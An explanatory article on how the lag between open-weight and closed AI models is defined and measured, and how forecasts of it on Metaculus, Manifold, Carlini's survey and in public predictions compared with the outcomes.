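# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones: forecasts compared with measurements

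## How the lag between open and closed models is defined and counted

In March 2023 the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable large language model (a program that learns from an enormous body of text and writes text of its own). OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its own servers, so outsiders could use it only through the company's app or programming interface. By that summer Meta and other developers were giving away weaker models that anyone could copy and run. On 28 September 2023 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), on whether a model that matched the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download by the end of 2024.

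The lag determines how long only a few companies have a new capability. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. It can do none of this once the model is on someone else's computer, where anyone can modify it and use it for almost any purpose, as TIME magazine put it in November 2024. So the lag is roughly the time governments and defenders have between first seeing a dangerous capability and everybody having it. It is also how long a company can charge for a capability before others give it away. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that open models of nearly equal ability, at a fraction of the cost, will wreck the leading developers' profit margins.

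### What counts as open

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's app or interface.

Forecasters in 2023 and 2024 mostly wrote "open source" rather than "open-weight". The phrase appears in the titles of two Metaculus questions, *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* and *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). In ordinary software the term means that anyone may read, change and pass on the code, but the forecasters nearly always meant that the weights were available. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, hosted the question *Will any open-source model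 achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* When a user asked what would count, the question's creator accepted any model whose weights people outside the organisation could get, including one that hackers stole and posted as a torrent. The creator conceded that open-source programmers use the term differently, and explained that the question was about misuse and proliferation. A licence clause forbidding commercial use hardly matters for that purpose.

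A few people did use "open source" in the stricter sense. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a "verifiably open source" model with a freely available codebase. A commenter pointed out that the answer then depended on whether Meta's Llama models counted, since Meta calls them open source and others insist that they are only open-weight. Forecasters who agreed entirely about the technology could therefore give very different probabilities.

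### Lag and score gap

The frontier is the best score that any model released up to a given date has reached on a benchmark, a standard test for models. On a chart of scores over time, one line shows the best closed score so far, and a lower line shows the best open-weight score. Each line steps up when a release sets a new record. The score gap on a given date is the vertical distance between the lines, in points. The lag is measured horizontally, as the number of months from a point on the open-weight line back to the date when the closed line passed the same score.

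The time lag and the score gap need not move together. If closed models' scores climb steadily at *r* points a month and open-weight models follow *L* months behind, the score gap is *r* × *L*. When closed models gain 1 point a month and open-weight models trail by 6 months, the gap is 6 points. If closed models then speed up to 2 points a month while the lag shrinks by a third, to 4 months, the gap grows by a third, to 8 points. People could cite the same chart as proof that open models are catching up or that they are falling behind. If closed models instead slow to half a point a month and the lag grows to 8 months, the score gap falls to 4 points.

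Some analysts publish both the lag in months and the gap in scores. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at 3 months and the average score gap at around 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that it estimates from results on many benchmarks. Seven points was about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and its GPT-5, a comparison readers need because a point has no meaning outside its own scale. The lag is better for comparing one test with another and for checking forecasts, because a month is the same unit on every test.

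### One lag, two dates

The lag can be measured by marking a benchmark's scale every five percentage points and counting the time between the release of the first closed model to pass each mark and the release of the first open-weight model to pass it. For several marks on various benchmarks, those models were OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, and R1, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Both models reason at length before they answer. The lag at those marks is 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

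That measurement is clean, but it can be plotted at either of two dates. On 20 January 2025, the backward-looking lag was 4.3 months, the time since closed models had reached R1's level. On 12 September 2024, the forward-looking lag was also 4.3 months, the time open-weight developers would take to reach o1-preview's level, but nobody could have known that then.

The lag behind the best closed model on any given day is also unknown. As long as open-weight models trail, none has matched that model yet, so the lag is still growing. OpenAI had already announced o3 when R1 came out, and R1 did not match it. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, even the improved R1 of May 2025 is about five points below o3.

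Averaging the lags of only those closed models that have already been matched, and dating each lag to the closed model's release, understates the lag for recent months. Suppose two closed models come out in January. An open-weight model matches one of them in April, and by October none has matched the other. The average over matched models is three months, but the true average is already at least six. The error is worst for the newest closed models, since only the quickest matches have had time to happen. A chart drawn this way would tend to bend towards zero at its right-hand end even if the true lag had not changed.

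Dating each lag to the open-weight release avoids this bias, because every lag counted this way has already ended. Analysts can therefore fairly compare this year's figure with last year's. However, the figure describes catching up with closed models that are no longer the best. A backward-looking lag of four months in May does not guarantee that open-weight models will match May's best closed model by September.

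### The four choices behind a figure

A published lag depends on the test, the match rule (what an open-weight model must do to count as having caught up), the date from which the closed model counts, and whether the lag is averaged over days or over releases. Different choices can give very different lags for the same models.

The choice of test alone can double the measured lag for R1. Cloutier and colleagues, who work for the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, scored models of that period on a set of benchmarks that included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert-level questions. On their scale, which sets the period's best result at 100, R1 fell 12.1 points short of o1. DeepSeek closed that gap only with the updated R1 of May 2025, which makes the lag 8.5 months instead of 4.3. A test can also become invalid if its questions get into a model's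 training data. One user commenting on the Manifold question about MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, noted that somebody had technically reached GPT-4's score already through "clear data contamination".

The rules for deciding when an open model has matched a closed one range from a single benchmark score to a statistical test. The MMLU question required only that an open model reach GPT-4's score of 86.4%. Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* required a model to equal or beat GPT-4 on at least three standard, general-purpose benchmarks. In Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, a copy of a question by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, a match means an average score at least as high as the closed model's over a diverse range of benchmarks. The name "GPT-4" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI kept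 updating the model. The question that required verifiable open source used the November 2023 version as its bar, not the original.

Epoch AI uses a looser rule. Because benchmark scores contain error, it resamples its data many times, re-estimates every model's ECI score each time, and counts a match if the open-weight model scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. An open-weight model can therefore count as a match even if it is probably somewhat worse. Under this rule, the average lag for January to May 2026 was four months. It rises to six if a match requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher.

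The lag also depends on which date is used for each model. Under Carlini's rule, a closed model counts from the day it is first available to a broad audience, such as anyone in the United States, and an open-weight model counts from the day people can download it. One could instead use the announcement, which for o3 came almost four months before release, or the end of training, which for GPT-4 came 218 days before release, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

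Because a closed model's record can stand for months, the lag also depends on whether it is counted from when the record was set or when it was beaten. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back to the earliest date on which any closed model reached the open-weight model's score. Epoch AI counts back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open-weight model. If a closed record stood from January until June and an open-weight model equalled it in July, the lag would be about six months by yaroslavvb's rule and about one month by Epoch AI's.

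The measured lag depends on how it is averaged. yaroslavvb counts one lag per open-weight release, which is the time since a closed model first scored as high. By this method, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 has a lag of 3.4 months because it matched GPT-5.4, although the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored nine index points higher. Epoch AI calculates the lag of the best available open-weight model for every day in its window, then averages those daily lags. The daily lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model is released.

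Suppose open-weight developers release one record-breaking model every six months, and each matches a closed model from four months earlier. The lag is always 4 months if it is counted once per release. If it is counted every day, it climbs from 4 months to 10 before the next release brings it back to 4, and it averages 7. Both figures are correct. The first is the age of the matched capability when a new open-weight model comes out, and the second is its average age for someone who downloads the best available open-weight model on a random date.

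### How to read a market price or a community forecast

Many forecasts about open-weight models come from prediction markets or forecasting platforms, which turn people's opinions into probabilities in different ways.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event. The basic contract, described by Wolfers and Zitzewitz in *Prediction Markets* (2004), pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying at 70 cents, and such purchases raise the price. A price of 70 cents can therefore be read as a 70% probability if traders care only about their average winnings and not about risk. But the economist Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that when traders disagree, the price only shows that their average belief lies within a range whose midpoint is the price. Wolfers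 and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that under a broad class of assumptions the price is usually close to that average. Manifold works the same way but uses play money, so its traders have less to lose by being careless.

Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities and compete for accuracy scores, medals and sometimes cash prizes. The site is not a market, because they buy no shares and stake no money, as the company explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. It takes the median of their forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. In an example from the Metaculus guide, forecasts of 80% and 60% produce a community forecast of 70%. A third forecast of 20% lowers it to 60%, and when the forecaster at 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%. The published number can therefore move without anyone changing their mind, which matters when a question has only a few dozen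 forecasters.

On either kind of site, the probability applies to the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question, rather than to the headline. Each forecast was also made on a particular date. Metaculus shows a community forecast of 99% beside its 2023 question about a downloadable GPT-4, but that was the forecast when the question closed, by which time there was little left to predict. The earlier part of the record shows what forecasters thought in the autumn of 2023.

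## Forecasting-platform questions about a downloadable model as good as GPT-4

Metaculus' question about a downloadable model as good as GPT-4 drew forecasts from 108 people. It resolved yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, five months before the question's deadline. By then nearly all the forecasters expected a yes, and Metaculus gives the spread of the last forecasts as 92% to 99.9%. No forecast from the autumn of 2023 has been found.

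A second Metaculus question gave open-source developers until 2027 to match GPT-4's capabilities. It also resolved yes, with 63 forecasters and a final community forecast of 99%, and again no early forecast has been found. For this one, though, Metaculus published the community's accuracy score, from which we can infer a little about the earlier forecasts. A forecaster who gives probability *p* to what actually happens scores 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*) points, so 50% scores zero and certainty scores 100. Metaculus averages the points over the question's planned duration. The community scored 22.0, about what a constant forecast of 58% would score over the whole period. Its average forecast was probably higher, because the question had resolved by the end of 2024 and the unused years count as zero. That average includes the final forecasts near 99%, so the first forecasts may still have been low.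 But if the community had spent half its time at 10%, its score would have been negative.

### A frontier model on New Year's Day

On 10 October 2023, RyanBeck and colleagues opened a group of questions on whether there would be a frontier open-source model on 1 January of 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. The group eventually drew 126 forecasters. The 2024 question resolved no. The community scored 91.8 on it, which corresponds to an average forecast of about a 5% chance of yes.

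The forecasts for 2025 did much worse. On 27 December 2024, the questions from RyanBeck and colleagues stood at 15% for 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028, which were apparently the community's figures. The 2025 question reached its deadline five days later, and Metaculus resolved it yes. Metaculus also ran a version conditional on whether an AI would win a coding competition in 2024. Its 18 forecasters put the chance of a frontier open-source model at 20% either way.

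These are the clearest forecasts on Metaculus that predate their outcome, and they favored the wrong answer. But with five days to go, forecasters are unlikely to have been badly mistaken about the technology. On 1 January 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview was more than three months old, and DeepSeek had not yet released R1, the open-weight model that caught up with it. If "frontier" had meant the best score that any model had reached, the question should have resolved no. Either the resolution criteria set a lower standard or whoever resolved the question read them generously. The 15% therefore probably reflects doubt about the meaning of "frontier" as much as doubt about open models.

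Metaculus annulled the 2026 question, so nobody's forecasts on it were scored. No public explanation has turned up. Metaculus lists the group's resolution date as 21 October 2025, so the cause cannot have been a dispute about which model was ahead ten weeks later, on 1 January 2026. A fault in the question itself is more likely, and the vague word "frontier" may well be that fault, but this is a guess.

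### Manifold's markets on GPT-4

Manifold lets anyone write a question and decide how it resolves, and its users asked about GPT-4 in many different ways. *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* relied on AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed reference model. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. An open model had to come within 1% of GPT-4's win rate, according to any judge, by the end of 2024. An open release of GPT-4 itself by OpenAI also counted.

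Manifold's *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating* used people's votes instead. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings like those in chess. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* was about whether a Meta model would have a higher average than GPT-4 on three benchmarks. Other markets covered GPT-4's score on MMLU, its November 2023 version, and when an open model would first beat GPT-4 on three general benchmarks.

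Few prices survive, and none of them clearly dates from 2023:

| Manifold market | Traders | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as GPT-4 by June 2024 | none found | 12%, undated | none found |
| Within 1% of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval by end of 2024 | none found | 83%, undated | none found |
| Above GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena by end of 2024 | 40 | 94% in September 2024 | none found |
| Beats the November 2023 GPT-4 in 2024 | 73 | 76% in January 2025 | N/A |
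| Meta model beats GPT-4's average by end of 2024 | 22 | none found | yes |
| Date of first open model better than GPT-4 | 7 | 88% on July to December 2024, seen in January 2025 | none found |

For the MMLU market, neither a price nor an outcome has turned up.

The most informative probabilities are the 12% for June 2024 and the 83% for the end of the year, which Manifold listed side by side. If the two markets had covered the same event, traders were putting about 71% on the second half of 2024, which is when Llama 3.1 405B came out. The probabilities are undated, however, so this may not have been a good forecast. Traders would have needed no foresight to give 12% in late June or 83% in the autumn.

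Doubts about June would have been reasonable in the spring. In January 2024 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that Google's Gemini and the open-weight Mixtral had brought the field close to a model that equalled GPT-4 on paper. The Interconnects article *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s* adds that an open model with GPT-4's test scores would be "only the first step". In March the programmer Simon Willison, who had counted no contenders for GPT-4's place a month earlier, listed several new ones, none with open weights.

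The two prices from January 2025 are odd in a different way. By then traders could look up every model released in 2024, yet Manifold still showed only a 76% chance that an open model had beaten the November 2023 GPT-4. The remaining uncertainty was about how the question would be resolved.

### How the wording decided outcomes

Users under both the AlpacaEval market and the Chatbot Arena market asked which GPT-4 the question meant. A comment on the LifeArchitect.ai page *GPT 4* lists four versions, dated 14 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023 and 25 January 2024. In May 2024 OpenAI added GPT-4o, a different model with nearly the same name. One trader under the AlpacaEval market asked whether 4o counted. Another thought that Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron had already settled the question if it meant the original GPT-4. The creator of the Arena market told Manifold users they could take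 "any of them", so an open model had to pass only the weakest version.

The market on the November 2023 version at least named its target, but it left nearly everything else open. An open model had to win on "at least X" major benchmarks, with X to be specified later by the creator, and a consensus of AI researchers had to recognise the win. The creator then seems to have stopped visiting the site. When Llama 3.1 405B appeared, traders on Manifold argued over whether it had the freely available codebase that the rules required. One said Meta had published its code for training and running the model. Another saw a strong case for resolving the market to no, since he thought the codebase was not freely available. A third objected that if "codebase" included training data, no company could ever qualify, because copyright would stop it from publishing the data. On 9 May, months after the deadline,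 the market resolved N/A, which cancelled the bets of all 73 traders even though the event had arguably happened.

The MMLU market avoided these arguments by requiring a single number, 86.4%, but that score was easy to fake. One Manifold user linked to a post from LMSYS Org, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, titled *Catch me if you can! How to beat GPT-4 with a 13B model*. The post demonstrated how to cheat. The group trained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card, on reworded versions of the test questions, which raised its scores to about GPT-4's level. Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching the training data for matching text, and that search misses reworded questions.

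The user asked whether the market would resolve yes only if there was no evidence of contamination, but the written rules didn't require that. Anyone who held enough yes shares could in principle have trained a contaminated model, published it and claimed the winnings. The market's creator agreed with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that the question was "pretty much" the same as Kokotajlo's own, on whether a model at least as good as GPT-4 would be available for download by the end of 2024. The two were the same only if nobody cheated, because a model that had memorised the answers to MMLU could satisfy the market's rules without being nearly as good as GPT-4. No price from Kokotajlo's market has been found either.

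Contamination also complicated the Meta market, but its creator handled it sensibly. The thresholds were GPT-4's scores: 86.4% on MMLU, 96.3% on a set of school science questions called ARC, and 95.3% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6% on MMLU and 96.9% on ARC. Meta did not report a HellaSwag score, probably because the questions had leaked into the training data, so the creator left that test out. The creator also cited the model's higher rating on Chatbot Arena and resolved the Manifold market yes.

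Leaving out HellaSwag probably made no difference. Llama needed only a little over 92.5% on it, almost 3 points below GPT-4's score, to have the higher three-test average. The testing methods are a better reason for doubt. The question specified few-shot scores, where the model first sees a few solved examples. Llama's scores were zero-shot, and on MMLU it also reasoned step by step before answering. Some of its 2.2-point lead on MMLU could have come from these differences. One commenter objected that the model was open-weight and not open source, and the question's creator replied that authorities disagreed.

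### Questions about o1 and later models

After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, forecasters turned to the next target and repeated some of the same mistakes. Manifold's question *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat* named o1 in its title, but only the weaker o1-preview was available at the time. When a user asked which model counted, the creator chose o1-preview. A trader who had already bet on o1 complained that this was "a substantial change from one model to a different model" and wanted the market cancelled.

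The eligible benchmarks changed too. At first an open model had to beat o1-preview on any two widely recognised benchmarks. A trader pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B already did, on one for multilingual mathematics and one for reading comprehension. Another trader suggested creative writing, at which o1-preview was poor. The creator then limited the question to benchmarks on which o1-preview led.

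The change of model probably mattered more than the change of benchmarks. R1 came out well before the 31 March deadline and matched or beat o1-preview on several benchmarks. But by SemiAnalysis's scores, DeepSeek did not catch up with the full o1 until its May 2025 update. So the edited question should have resolved yes, while the question the first traders thought they were betting on might well have resolved no. I have not found how the question actually resolved.

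Some forecasters doubted that the best open-weight developers would keep giving their models away. The AI policy writer Dean Ball gave DeepSeek "12 months, max" before it stopped. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a Manifold market, *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?*, on whether DeepSeek would publish the weights of its next frontier-class model within three months of releasing it. DeepSeek published an improved R1 on 28 May 2025 and called it a minor upgrade. One trader answered that the gap between open models and the closed frontier on two hard question sets had shrunk from about 10 percentage points to about 2. The market, which drew 25 traders, resolved yes on 13 June.

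Fewer than three of Ball's twelve months had passed by then, so the result could not show whether he was right. Mowshowitz admitted an "off by one" error and opened a new market with the dates set a year later. His question is still worth keeping separate from the others, because a forecast of the lag assumes that some capable developer will keep publishing weights, and no benchmark can test that.

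Traders were less hopeful about difficult mathematics. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* stood at 15%, with 108 traders. For a yes, a Chinese model, open or closed, had to score above 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, before the end of the year. OpenAI had reported that score for o3 in December 2024. Epoch AI also had to verify the result, so the low probability reflects both the chance that no model was good enough and the chance that nobody would check one in time.

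By contrast, traders were confident that an open-weight model would beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* allows until the end of 2026, and its probability rose from 75% with 6 traders to 86% with 14 by February. Much of that confidence is explained by the rules, which only require an open-weight model to beat Opus 4.5 in one major category of benchmarks where Opus 4.5 led when the question was written. An open model could therefore satisfy the question while remaining worse at most things. One trader, apparently a bot, bought yes because of this rule and put the chance at about 88%. No comparable question about matching GPT-5 was found.

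### Questions about leaderboards

Open models will eventually pass GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 if they keep improving at all. Taking first place on a leaderboard is harder because the top closed models keep improving too, so an open model can do it only if the lag disappears, at least by that measure. Forecasters gave much lower odds on questions about first place. Metaculus' *Will a Llama model be ranked #1 overall* (2024) asked about Chatbot Arena at the end of September 2024. It was open for one day, two weeks before the deadline, and 28 forecasters gave it an 18% chance. It resolved no.

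In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months will a large language model*, the final forecast of 88 people gave only a 30% chance that a model from a Chinese organisation would rank among the top three on Chatbot Arena within twelve months. R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, three days after its release. R1 is an open-weight model, though the question it settled covered any Chinese model. People also traded about $35,000 on whether an open model would have one of the three highest scores at any point by the end of 2025, according to Accrue's *Will an open-source AI model become Top 3 this year?* The outcome of that market has not been found.

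On two Manifold markets, traders predicted a number instead of a rank. On 24 May 2024, the highest-rated closed model on Chatbot Arena was GPT-4o (1287 points) and the highest-rated open model was Llama 3 70B (1203). In December, traders in Manifold's *What will the highest elo of an open-source model on chatbot arena* (2024) expected the best open model to end the year on 1286, which would put it a little over seven months behind GPT-4o. With only weeks left, though, they were mostly reading the leaderboard. They also had to ask what counted as open, because Athene-V2, a strong candidate, was licensed for personal use only. The market's creator decided that the public must be able to legally download an open model's weights and publish its output.

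The second market concerned the score gap in coding, which was 58 rating points in July 2024. Manifold's *EOY 2025* (2024) asked whether the gap would be under 50 points at the end of 2025, and its few traders put the chance at 29% in January 2025. The threshold is only a small change from the July 2024 gap, since by the Elo formula a 58-point lead means winning about 58% of votes and a 50-point lead about 57%. One trader expected the ratings of the best models to bunch together as the Arena reached its limits, which would shrink the gap without open models catching up.

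Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025) dates from 18 July 2025 and gave OpenAI until October to release an open-weight model that reached that rank on Chatbot Arena. The September forecast, listed beside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API* (2023), was 20%. OpenAI had already released its gpt-oss models in August, so forecasters' doubts by then were about the ranking.

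Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* (2025) lists the possibility that an open-source model will top the Arena's text leaderboard, but no price for it has turned up. FutureSearch's *Open weight LLM overtaking closed weight*, a forecast that appears to be machine-written, states that no open-weight model has ever held first place outright on any broad ranking. If that is correct, an open-source model topping the Arena would be the first to do so.

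The broadest questions were the hardest to settle. Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI* was about AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that open-source AI would become unbeatable. The market's probability fell to 1% by late 2025. One trader called this "kinda wild" because, under the question's description, open models that were merely more cost-efficient than closed ones would also count. Another pointed to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that he thought matched the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost.

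Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?* defined winning as a mixture of output, real-world use and prestige, and 118 people traded on it. One proposal was to resolve it at 25%, which was open models' 30% share of the text generated through OpenRouter (a service that passes users' requests to many models) minus 5 points for lower prestige. A user objected that this was a little arbitrary, and the market resolved at 7%.

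## Surveys and public predictions about the length of the lag

Most questions on Metaculus and Manifold asked whether an open-weight model would pass some mark by some date. Nicholas Carlini asked how many months open-weight models would trail closed ones. On 25 November 2024, he put about 30 questions to readers of his website in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). He thought people with confident opinions about AI usually state them too vaguely to refute, so half of the questions asked for the probability of a definite event, and the other half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. Readers gave such a range, in months, for the lag in 2027 and again for 2030.

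### Carlini's question and the answers

Carlini defines the lag as the release date of the best open model minus the release date of the first closed model of equal ability. If several open models differ only marginally, his wording, reproduced in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, counts the earliest date. Suppose an open model released in January equals a closed model from the previous September, and a marginally better open model comes out in June. The lag stays at four months under this rule, but would rise to nine without it.

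Carlini counts the lag once, at the open model's release, so if every open-weight developer had stopped publishing in 2026, the answer for 2027 would still be the lag at the last release. Forecasters who expected DeepSeek and its rivals to stop releasing model weights therefore could not express that expectation in their answers.

In his note on the question, Carlini put the current delay at about two years, based on GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, and described it as "fairly consistent since GPT-2 was first trained". The delay between those two models is 23.5 months if counted from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, but Carlini's own rule counts from its release, which gives 16 months. In the same month, Ben Cottier, the lead researcher on an Epoch AI report, told TIME that the best open models were about one year behind. The two estimates of the current delay differed by a factor of two, and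 a reader who started from Carlini's 24 months may well have set their range too high.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, looked at the answers the following February. It was too early to grade them, but he could already tell that many had to be wrong. On a question about competitive programming, the 90% ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no possible result lay inside more than half of them, even though people could have entered 0 to 100 to be sure of including it. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, and he saw it both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought language models would never do anything useful. The ranges for the lag were therefore probably too narrow as well.

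Someone copied the lag question to Manifold, once for each year. The expected lag was 9.3 months for 2027, as of May 2026. For 2030, Manifold showed 14 months in September 2025. The site also gives the probability that the lag will exceed each of six cut-offs:

| Lag longer than | In 2027 | In 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 82% | 71% |
| 2 months | 72% | 67% |
| 6 months | 50% | 65% |
| 12 months | 26% | 56% |
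| 24 months | 6% | 19% |
| 48 months | 2% | 6% |

Only two people had traded on 2027 and four on 2030, so these are barely market prices. Subtracting each row of the 2030 column from the one above gives a 29% chance of no lag, 15% of a lag of up to a year, and 37% of one to two years. It's hard to see why a short lag would be so much less likely than either no lag or a longer one. Somebody probably bet on a couple of the options and nobody corrected the rest.

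The 2027 column is smoother and shows even odds of a lag above six months, a little longer than the four-month average Epoch AI measured for early 2026. The difference between 9.3 and 14 months does not show that traders expected the lag to grow between 2027 and 2030, because the two prices were taken eight months apart and come from a handful of people.

One trader called a lag of more than 24 months in 2027 "almost mathematically impossible" because DeepSeek's R1 had already matched, or nearly matched, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. This was wrong, because an open model released in December 2027 could beat R1 but only match the closed models of early 2025, which would put it almost three years behind. But later releases have made the trader nearly right. By the scores of Cloutier and colleagues, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in the spring of 2026. Anthropic released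 Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, so an open model better than Opus 4.5 should match a closed model released then or later, and a lag of 24 months could occur only in the last weeks of 2027. The 6% probability that Manifold still showed in May therefore looks too high.

### What people predicted in public

Public predictions are mostly of the kind Carlini complained about. They give a direction and seldom a number of months.

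The best-known public prediction is in a memo by an unnamed Google researcher. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after someone leaked it on a public chat server. They had verified that it came from Google, but said they disagreed with it. The researcher thought Google's models still had a slight edge in quality but that "the gap is closing astonishingly quickly", and predicted that open alternatives would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's models too, unless the company became more open.

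Two months earlier, someone had leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, and hobbyists had started adapting it within days. They could afford to because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights form large tables of numbers. Freely changing a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns means adjusting 16.8 million numbers. LoRA restricts the change to the product of two thin tables, for instance one that is 4,096 by 2 and another that is 2 by 4,096. Together these hold 16,384 numbers, about a thousandth as many.

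The researcher put the cost of such an update at around $100 and, because people can stack updates, expected many small improvements to add up faster than a large company could retrain a giant model.

The memo's evidence that open models had nearly caught up was weak. Vicuna, a model that cost $300 to train, had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard, but the judge was GPT-4 and the researcher admitted the method was suspect. Users comparing another model, Koala, with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. ChatGPT could still have been preferred more often, for example if 45% of users chose it, 30% chose Koala and 25% had no preference.

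Harder tests show a much larger gap in 2023. Cloutier and colleagues later scored Llama 2 70B, which Meta released two months after the memo leaked, at 39.9 on a set of four benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Votes on short chats probably didn't reflect most of that difference.

According to TechYes, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division, believed the memo was real and disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail.

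In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that open models would fall further behind closed ones. In one essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, he expected "far more divergence" between the two, with a dramatic change in the next couple of years. In another, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that open source would have "a much harder time competing". He did not say how many months behind open models would fall.

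A month later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in an open letter, "We expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry." This is the boldest of the predictions, since it means that the lag would disappear and companies with closed models would have to catch up with Meta. In the passage TIME quotes, Zuckerberg also said that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, which is a reason for Meta to keep publishing them but doesn't explain why they would be the best. Meta also had an interest in persuading developers to build on Llama. In August 2026, when Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) described an American market increasingly dominated by closed models.

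Epoch AI's outlook in November 2024 was more cautious and also depended on Meta. TIME reported that the lag could shrink further if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly, as most people expected. But Llama 4 did little for open models, and Cloutier and colleagues blame it for ending the excitement that R1 had started.

One prediction did include a date and a target. In December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, the pseudonymous commentator teortaxesTex wrote that models effectively at o3's level could exist by the third quarter of 2025. They would fit into 256 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single server can hold, and produce more than 40 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. The commentator said this was "basically" a matter of whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had the computing power and the political will to train such a model and upload it.

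OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the prediction implied a lag of less than six months. The LessWrong user jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, marked it "False, but close", because DeepSeek reached about o3's score one quarter late. Still, teortaxesTex wrote "can have", which is weaker than "will have", and made the prediction conditional on what DeepSeek's founder could and would do.

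Other forecasts from this period concern who will publish open models. The AI researcher Will Brown predicted in 2025 that at least five serious Western developers would be releasing "great open models" within a year. The annual State of AI report predicted that a major AI company would return to publishing open frontier models to win over the American administration. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* specifies that the model must be at or near the frontier and that the company must explicitly link it to American competitiveness or policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do not count, because they came out before the prediction and were a tier below the frontier. State of AI also predicted that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks, but this forecast about capability did not specify a lag.

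We found no expert panel's forecast of the lag in months. Some of the most detailed forecasts of AI's future barely cover open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* criticises this omission in AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which a few companies race to build superhuman AI. The post argues that open models matter even if they lag, because their risks are much harder to mitigate.

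Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told TIME that governments could worry less about open models if the gap with closed ones kept widening. If the gap narrowed, she said, governments would have to consider regulating open development, which has no central company to regulate.

### Why the lag might grow

Aschenbrenner's argument is about secrecy. Until around 2022, AI researchers published their best methods, so a newcomer with enough money and chips could use them. By 2024 the leading companies had stopped publishing, and he thought they were making nearly all the progress in methods.

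Aschenbrenner also expected developers to run short of useful internet text to train on, which he called the "data wall". He predicted that some companies would find a way past it, perhaps through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or by training on text written by models. Open-weight developers, he thought, would not be able to read how those companies had done it. He admitted that his forecast was uncertain because a closed company could also fail to solve the data shortage.

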